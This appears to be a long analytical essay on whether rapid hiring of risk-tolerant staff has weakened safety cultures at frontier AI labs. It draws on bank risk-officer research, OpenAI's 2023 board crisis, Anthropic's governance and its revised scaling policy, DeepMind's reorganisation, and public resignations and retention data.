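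In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It shows that many people inside the labs are worried and will say so under their own names, but they chose to sign, so they can't be assumed to represent their colleagues. The petition asked only for American support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. It also explained that no company wants to slow down alone, so an engineer could sign it and still work to speed up his own company's next model.

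A better survey would ask employees about a particular launch, such as whether the company should wait when a new model is ready but one test for biological misuse will take another four weeks and a rival is about to release something similar. If answers across the company shifted towards launching while those of early employees stayed the same, that would suggest dilution by new hires. If early employees' answers shifted too, the newcomers might have persuaded them, or they might be responding to pressure from competitors. To investigate, the lab could check whether the shift was greatest in teams that had taken on the most builders.

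The researchers would also need to follow up the people who left. Otherwise they could mistake the departure of people who disagreed for a change of mind among those who stayed. Staff would have to trust that their managers could not identify them, because an employee who has millions of dollars in shares and knows which answer the company admires has the same reason to give a rehearsed answer as a candidate in the culture interview. The practical obstacles are smaller, since Anthropic collected its 1,334 replies in four days.

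## Who decides when safety and speed conflict

Suppose a survey found that most of a lab's engineers would launch a new model without waiting four weeks for the last safety test. The person who had to approve the launch could still delay it to see the results. A lab like this could hire builders for their speed without trying to change their opinions, and rely on someone else to stop them.

The arrangement fails if that person can't refuse in practice, or if people who want to launch can replace her or rewrite the rules she enforces.

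### Risk officers in banks

Banks employ risk-takers on purpose. A trader may collect several years of bonuses on a bet that usually earns a little but occasionally loses a huge amount. Banks therefore also employ risk officers to limit what traders can do.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, tested whether banks with powerful risk officers fare better. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each company:

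1. whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
2. whether that officer was one of its executives
3. whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
4. how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
6. whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

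The study used a chief risk officer's pay as a sign of power. It combined six facts about each company into one score, using a statistical method to find the weights that best captured the differences between companies, so the researchers didn't have to decide which facts mattered most. Companies had a chief risk officer in 81% of the yearly records, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 21%.

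The main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average company's tail risk was 4.7%. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better returns for shareholders. From 1995 to 2010, a company's tail risk tended to be lower in the year after its own score was higher.

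Strong risk officers may not have caused all of this. A cautious bank may both make safer loans and give its risk officer more power, in which case the officer's power partly reflects the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this in the decade after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The companies with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over that decade and did not strengthen it more than others did. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, though the researchers acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

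If labs resemble banks, a powerful safety officer probably helps, but a lab that loses its caution may also take away the officer's power. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a chief risk officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its safety policy. In October 2024 it gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had plenty of power, but he was less independent than a bank's risk officer is supposed to be, because he also helped lead the research that the policy might stop.

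In the study, companies with stronger risk management did not earn better returns for shareholders outside the crisis years. This is a warning for a lab that sells shares to the public, because investors may value such controls only after trouble has started. They also have less reason to value them at an AI lab than at a bank, because a bank's bad bets hurt its own shareholders, while a dangerous model could hurt people with no connection to the company.

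### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

Few boards have had more formal power over an AI lab than OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, so no investor could vote the directors out, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only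 Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors could still legally refuse, but they would have been left running a lab with almost no researchers while its former researchers carried on the same work at Microsoft under Altman. A lab's staff can therefore overrule the people who formally control it if enough of them are willing to leave together and have somewhere to go. This gives a lab a reason to care whom it hires, even if it never gives new hires a say over launches.

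Recent hires and longer-serving employees together forced Altman's return. The company had roughly doubled in size during 2023, so about half of its staff in November were new. Only about 70 people did not sign the letter, so even if all of them had joined before 2023, most of the longer-serving staff must have signed.

The letter is also poor evidence that the staff wanted to take more risks. Some signatories admired Altman, and some probably feared that the company would collapse. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have made many of them a lot of money. A person who signed for any of these reasons might still have supported a longer safety test.

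It is also unclear whether the directors acted because of safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it about ChatGPT before the launch. If she is right, safety was part of why the board lost trust in him. The staff were also defending a popular chief executive, whereas a board that only delayed a model by four weeks would threaten nobody's job and might meet much less resistance.

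OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the agreement, a safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model. This authority is clear, but it may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

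### A promise of computing power

OpenAI's safety researchers had learned earlier that a promise meant little if they couldn't enforce it. In July 2023 the company set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the four years.

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's supply grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total.

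Leike resigned in May 2024, writing on social media that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

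Leike had lost an argument with his managers and joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks, so he was hardly neutral. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have been his colleagues. But Altman did not publicly dispute the complaint. He replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Leike's safety team at OpenAI had to get its chips from people who also needed them to train and run products. A bank's risk officer would be in a similar position if she had to ask the traders for her budget. Leike blamed the company's leadership and did not mention new hires. ChatGPT's success had by then given those leaders a strong reason to use chips for products, and they might have done so even without hiring anyone new.

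### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders wanted people with no financial interest in the company to have power over it. In 2023 they created a body for this purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It does not approve each launch. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board as it stood in early October. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan for three of its four seats, and the fourth was vacant. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the other three seats. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so he would have decided if the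 Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, its founders also gained a special vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. Anthropic described their voting rights in its prospectus:

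| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders set up | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors |
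| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

A risk-tolerant builder who joins Anthropic therefore gets very little formal control. Even thousands of such builders, voting together with every outside investor, could not outvote the founders on general matters. To change the lab, they would have to persuade the founders, make themselves too useful to lose, or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

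The founders and staff together have more power. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports it. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if the company disagreed about whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees and neutralise their control. Mowshowitz likewise concluded from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the Trust with the employees' help.

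Such an alliance needs all seven founders, so any one of them could block it. But everyone whose support it needs would own a lot of stock. NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined stake at an estimated $232 billion. If a delay threatened the share price, a founder who fears AI and a new employee who joined for the money might both lose a fortune by waiting.

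Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust would be especially cautious if it did take charge. He expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so they may be better at recognising a badly run company than an unsafe model.

### What a written rule did inside Anthropic

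Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how the policy affected people who had other priorities. The policy required strong protection against users who trick Claude into helping them make chemical or biological weapons. After researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers, other teams had to run them cheaply in the live product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption.

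Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with staff from different departments to coordinate them. Anthropic had published a report explaining why its safeguards were good enough, so anyone who suggested loosening a filter heard that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models so well without something very like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

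This is some of the best evidence that a lab can restrain its builders without changing their minds. An engineer who thought the filters were a waste of time still had to make them work. But Karnofsky helped invent such policies and was defending a new version of Anthropic's, so he had reasons to think well of their results. The company's leaders also supported the goal in the case he describes. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone knew the leaders had publicly committed to that goal, so anyone who endangered it could expect objections. A rule that depends on the leaders' support offers much less protection when the leaders want to go faster.

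### Who dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment nine months before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

The commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. When Anthropic dropped the commitment, it also turned several of its other promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

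Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed what it promises for future models. It had promised strong protection for those models unless rivals went without it. Now it promises less, and will do more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, it no longer makes a unilateral promise to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments.

Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy. He writes, "I take significant responsibility for this change."

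Karnofsky thought Anthropic could no longer meet its old targets in time. The company's leaders expected that their models might reach the next danger thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure them against governments by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He also thought the prospect of a pause distorted the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not believe this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want to rely on that.

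Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. More than nine months later, after a large experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a lab that stopped work amid such uncertainty would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

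Karnofsky's account is strong evidence against one version of the capture argument, that risk-tolerant hires persuaded Anthropic to change its policy. He joined full-time in January 2025, so a recent hire did help change the policy. But he wasn't a risk-tolerant builder. He had spent years funding work on AI safety, and in 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He also says he never wanted such policies to make a careful lab stop while others carried on, so Anthropic's newer staff probably didn't talk him into this view.

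*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes a passage from the old policy, under which changes needed a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board's approval and consultation with the Trust. If the company followed that procedure and Kaplan was still the Responsible Scaling Officer, two founders proposed the change. Builders hired in 2025 may have welcomed it, but the procedure gave them no formal role.

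Recent hires could still have influenced the new policy indirectly. Karnofsky argues that if safety rules demand a lot of work for a modest benefit, employees will obey only the letter of the rules and come to resent safety in general. A lab that hires thousands of people who doubt the danger will probably face more of this resentment, and its leaders may relax the rules to avoid it. Comments on drafts of the new policy could show whether this happened, especially if the strongest complaints about the old one came from teams with many recent hires.

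### The critics and the company's reply

Few critics argue that Anthropic should have left in place a promise it was not going to honour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting this in advance. But he thinks it broke promises that others had relied on, and that outsiders can now treat its commitments only as statements of intent.

Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to take the pledge seriously. Mowshowitz reprints comments from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, who had once scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Oliver Habryka, who has followed the company closely, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He said Karnofsky was an exception and had always described it to him as a weaker commitment. Habryka's account supports Karnofsky's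 claim that he did not change his mind, and also suggests that many of Karnofsky's colleagues understood the pledge differently.

Hubinger replied in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had only said the policy stated clear conditions for a pause, and that this was true even though Anthropic might later change them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. An Anthropic spokesperson had rejected a similar complaint about an earlier revision by pointing to the company's formal process for changing the policy. That process prevents a single manager from quickly rewriting the policy, but it can't stop the founders from changing it if they and the board all agree. By July 2026 the policy had reached Version 3.4.

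Another commenter objected that few people had mentioned money. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold its shares, and so did Karnofsky through his wife. The people deciding whether the promise still made sense would have borne much of the cost of keeping it, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Sam Bowman, another researcher at Anthropic, defended the change, saying the company had misjudged how willing governments and rivals would be to cooperate. He said the new commitments still had some force because they offered much more transparency that outsiders could verify. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides to proceed partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve the report. GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably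 because of these reports, though they noted that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. The company's recent pause in general releases may be such a case. If so, it would show that the founders can choose to wait without a rule that forces them to, but not that they would still wait after a rival had taken their customers.

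*The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by the Center for AI Safety and others, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of lobbying for self-serving regulation and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a longer case against Anthropic. It alleges that the company lobbied to weaken or kill two AI safety bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. Anthropic did support a later Californian law, SB 53, so its record on regulation is mixed at worst.

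People with very different views signed the statement. The signatories named in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) include Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and the man known online as Beff Jezos, who helped found a movement to speed up technology. Nate Soares, whose institute wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, also signed. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation, but they are unlikely to agree on what the company should do instead.

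The founders' voting power prevents newly hired builders from taking control of the company, which is reassuring to anyone worried about capture. The Center for AI Safety sees that power as part of the problem, because outsiders have little means of stopping the founders either. Founder control preserves whatever attitude to risk the founders have, so if Remmelt Ellen is right that they were accelerationists from the start, it protects accelerationism instead of caution.

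At the stock exchange on 19 November, the day after the statement appeared, Amodei addressed doubts about Anthropic's independence. He promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and said the money it had raised made it easier to do the right thing. A company with over $80 billion in new capital can afford to delay a model for a few months, but its new shareholders bought their shares expecting growth. Amodei has made it harder for them to insist on growth, but only for as long as he and the other founders agree with each other.

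### DeepMind and its owner

Google DeepMind's leaders have less freedom than Anthropic's because they work for a company that can replace them. Although they had an ethics agreement, DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one.

Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026, Reuters reported in *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (Business Times, 2026). Its account drew on interviews with seven people who knew about the development of Google's Gemini models. On 5 August Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chair, with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. Gemini's two original technical co-leads left at the same time to found a start-up. The next day, staff learned that some teams would move from DeepMind into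 Google itself. Reuters called the changes a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy.

In April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, after Anthropic showed a preview of its Claude Mythos model. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Reuters' sources linked the reorganisation to Google's attempt to catch up.

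New hires are a poor explanation for these events. Brin co-founded Google, and Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind before Google bought it. An owner worried about its rivals could have made the same changes even if DeepMind had never hired a risk-tolerant builder. Noam Shazeer, the obvious example of such a builder, had already left in June.

The change of leadership does not prove that DeepMind has become less careful. Kavukcuoglu may insist on the same safety tests as Hassabis did, and a team that moves into Google may keep its old reviewers. But moving a team could matter even if nobody weakens a test. A DeepMind researcher who wants to stop a launch can appeal to the lab's own head, who may share her fears about AI. If her team reports to a Google product manager instead, she may have to appeal to someone whose main worry is that Gemini is behind schedule.

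## Who resigns, and what resignations show

A researcher who keeps losing such appeals can resign. Anthropic began that way, when its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Among them were Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research; Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy; and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3.

Former employees told Nolan that the group doubted whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman played a part. Safety was probably the main reason for the split, but not the only one.

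### What the founders left behind

If cautious people leave a lab as builders arrive, both changes shift its culture. In a hypothetical lab of 150 people, 50 put caution first. If ten of the 50 leave, the cautious share falls from 33% to 29%. If the lab then hires 60 people who do not put caution first, the share falls to 20%. Hiring lowers the share more than the resignations do in this example, but a headcount understates the loss if one of the ten was head of research and influenced which projects got computing power.

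No published survey compares opinion at OpenAI before and after the split. The company already had rival camps, and the safety camp lost some of its most senior members but did not disappear. Ilya Sutskever stayed, and Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in January 2021 to work on alignment, though both had left by mid-2024.

If Remmelt Ellen is right, the founders were also unusual in wanting to build large models quickly but release them slowly. OpenAI therefore lost some of its strongest believers in scale, along with people who might have held back a product. Their absence may have made it easier to launch ChatGPT. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, while Amodei was still there, so his presence had not prevented an early launch.

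The split mattered again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Some of the senior researchers who might have supported the board if they had stayed were by then running a rival, Anthropic, with Amodei. The Information reported that the board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined.

That rival now competes with OpenAI for customers, chips and engineers. So people who leave a lab over safety can speed it up, both by no longer arguing for delay inside it and by competing with it from outside.

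### Jacob Coxon, and a colleague who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

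Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

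Coxon did not blame new hires, and he was one himself. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, so he arrived at about the same time as Andrej Karpathy, and he worked on the same stage of training. Someone looking only at his job history might have taken him for an eager builder. He could not judge whether Anthropic had become less careful, because he had not seen it before its recent growth. He could compare it with OpenAI, and he criticised both.

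Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" in the culture about OpenAI and China, and that this could help people justify pushing ahead quickly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed that they believe this, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, a somewhat longer period. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and added that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

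Hubinger did not concede that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. The 10% figure is his personal estimate, and other experts would give very different ones. His admission about the missing plan is better evidence, because he helps run the research and has a strong incentive to make it look successful.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

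Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, yet one left and the other stayed. They probably disagree about what a resignation achieves. Even a frightened researcher has a reason to stay if he expects a less worried person to replace him. So when a frightened researcher leaves, that doesn't show that those who remain are less frightened, and it is weak evidence of how the balance of views in the lab has changed.

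### Shaya Zarkesh on his own judgement

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in about late August, a week or two before Coxon, but did not publicly explain why until November. He had joined in October 2024 to train Claude to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

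He thinks the founders were sincere and that Anthropic still selects altruistic people. But he worries that if such people believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they will see keeping it ahead as a good deed and find it easier to give up a safety principle that might lose it the lead. He was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that risked falling behind.

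According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He counts the loss of the pledge to pause among the results. He also says Anthropic reversed a decision to drop "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store a customer's data.

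Zarkesh gives an insider's account of how Anthropic justifies its work and how he justified his own. Anthropic defends its speed largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead, so its defence weakens if it views its rivals more charitably. An employee who thinks of himself as an altruist finds it extremely uncomfortable to consider that his work may do harm. Zarkesh says he did not realise how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left. While he still worked there, he called the culture a "hive mind", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter.

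Zarkesh blames the founding strategy and, like Coxon, does not blame new hires. If he is right, choosing recruits more carefully would not have helped much. It might have made things worse, because sincere altruists have the strongest reason to want the lab they consider good to be ahead of its competitors.

Zarkesh also thinks the pressure on Anthropic depends partly on what it believes about its rivals, whereas in the simplest argument about competition, rivals leave a lab no choice. He therefore wants the labs to build enough trust to agree on a way of slowing down together. He praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally keep private. If he is right, Anthropic should become more willing to wait as it learns that its rivals share its worries, but it should not if rivals' sales matter more than their intentions.

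Zarkesh calls himself an early employee, but he joined more than three years after Anthropic was founded, so his account of its first years must come from other people. He also credits Anthropic with some recent sacrifices: letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Anthropic would not have done any of these if it were never willing to fall behind.

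Since leaving, he has had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He may have absorbed their outlook, as he once absorbed Anthropic's. Either way, his experience supports one premise of the argument for hiring builders, that colleagues can change how a recruit thinks, though his colleagues made it easier for him to accept going faster.

Both men's silence about new hires is only modest evidence against capture. Zarkesh addressed his letter to former colleagues he hoped to persuade, so he had reason not to accuse some of them of ruining the company. Joe Benton, who left the safety team at about the same time, also blamed competition. But all three left within a few weeks of each other and took part in the same public argument, so their accounts are not independent. Zarkesh says that recent events made him feel compelled to speak, and Fortune reported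 in September that dissenting employees were asking others to consider whether they wanted to keep contributing to the work.

### How many people stay

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published the best-known retention figures in 2025. Fortune (2025) gave them as 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. SignalFire's own summary, *#2 AI Labs*, adds 64% for Meta and defines the measure as the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. Fortune instead described the group as people hired over the last two years, which would include new recruits who had hardly had time to leave.

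The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). Pasricha counted only 85 employees at the company at the start of 2023, so the figure probably describes about a hundred people. Each departure would change it by about one percentage point, and Anthropic's lead over DeepMind could depend on just two people. The gap with OpenAI is much harder to explain by chance.

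The figure is some evidence that growth did not quickly drive out these early recruits, most of whom came from the AI safety community. If it had, fewer should have stayed two years. But the figure covers them only until early 2025 at the latest. Most of the present staff, and nearly all the famous builders, joined too late to be counted, so the figure cannot show whether cautious people have left because of these newer arrivals. No later report seems to give comparable figures for all three labs.

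DeepMind's figure may already be out of date. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that departures had led some people to question whether the lab could stay at the forefront, at a time when it was releasing models more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reported that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers join Anthropic. That figure covers only researchers who left, so it does not show how many stayed.

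Staff may stay for reasons unrelated to a lab's values. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* recommends Anthropic's disciplined interviews to young companies as a way to keep staff. That fits Benjamin Schneider's idea that people leave less often when an organisation has chosen them for fit. But SignalFire invests in start-ups and was advising them, and it did not test whether the interviews caused Anthropic's high retention. People would also have stayed because Anthropic's shares were rising in value, including some who had lost faith in the company.

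### Who was arriving

Resignations don't show who joins a lab. In the same 2025 report, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. OpenAI had about two and a half times as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2023. If eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, an OpenAI employee was only about three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee. The ratios also cover engineers of every kind, and some may have moved for better pay or more interesting work.

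Several prominent people who worry about AI joined Anthropic while others were leaving. Leike came from OpenAI in May 2024, and Holden Karnofsky started full-time in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025, less than a year before Coxon, Zarkesh and Benton left. Judging whether the company was losing its cautious people overall requires counting both the recruits and the leavers.

The published reasons for joining are no more representative than the published reasons for leaving. Carlsmith says in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he speaks only for himself, but he showed the post to communications staff at both employers before publishing it. Someone who joined mainly for the shares would be unlikely to write such a post.

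Hiring one cautious person does not necessarily make up for losing another. A new researcher who helps write Claude's principles may have no say over a launch, while the person who left might have run the tests that a launch depended on.

### Why a resignation is weak evidence

If 80% of recruits stay for two years, about 11% leave each year. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would lose about 530 people a year, or ten a week. Zarkesh writes that not many people leave Anthropic, and by industry standards he may well be right. Even so, with that many leavers a journalist could always find one who was terrified and another who was bored.

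The few who publicly explain why they left are not typical of everyone who leaves. Someone who thinks a lab is endangering the world has a reason to say so publicly, while someone who thinks it is too slow can join a faster one and has little to gain from denouncing their old employer. The founders of Mirendil, for example, left Anthropic to build something of their own. Public resignations will therefore make it look as if cautious people are leaving and builders are staying, even when both groups leave at the same rate.

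Some well-known people who resigned have said too little about why to support any of the three views. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, the same month the company dropped its pledge to pause. He wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril. The timing alone doesn't show that the two events were connected. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter painfully short of specifics, with only hints of tension inside the company. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma said he had just wanted to say an honest goodbye before a period of quiet.

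Employees who stay could lose valuable shares by speaking out. Anthropic gives new staff no shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left two months before that. Giving up those shares makes it easier to believe that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he was right. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to a rival's reputation, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

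Contracts can also keep departing employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and risking the shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. The silence of people who left before then doesn't show that they were happy with OpenAI's safety work, because they may have been protecting most of their savings.

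A larger audience doesn't make a resignation stronger evidence. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within a week, by paddo's count, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI got. But Leike described a specific dispute inside his company, while Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

### Records that would show more

A lab's personnel records would be far more useful than its leavers' letters if they were broken down by team and year of joining. A single company-wide departure rate can hide a sharp rise in one team. In a hypothetical lab of 5,000 people, 300 work on safety, and 10% of staff leave each year, both in safety and elsewhere. If the rate among the 300 triples to 30% and the rate elsewhere stays the same, the company-wide rate rises only to about 11%, so managers could still tell investors that turnover had hardly changed.

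The year someone joined matters because long-serving staff are richer and have had longer to tire of the job. If safety researchers hired in 2022 start to leave, the fair comparison is with engineers hired in 2022. If both groups leave at the same rate, money or exhaustion is a likely cause. This comparison will matter more once Anthropic's employees can freely sell their shares, because people of every opinion will be able to afford to leave.

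If safety researchers leave faster, when and where they leave would help explain why. If capture is the cause, the gap in departure rates should open first in departments that recently hired or promoted builders. If competition is the cause, the gap should open across the company at about the same time, perhaps after a rival's launch. Zarkesh's account predicts that many people with doubts will stay for years because their colleagues keep persuading them that the work is good. Exit records would miss those people, so the lab would also need to ask its staff, in confidence, whether they had thought about leaving.

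The records should cover builders too. A lab could check how many of them resigned in the six months after it delayed one of their launches, where they went, and whether they released something similar there with fewer tests. It could also have an outsider ask everyone who leaves the same set of questions, keep the answers from managers, and ask again a year later, when former employees have less reason to hold back.
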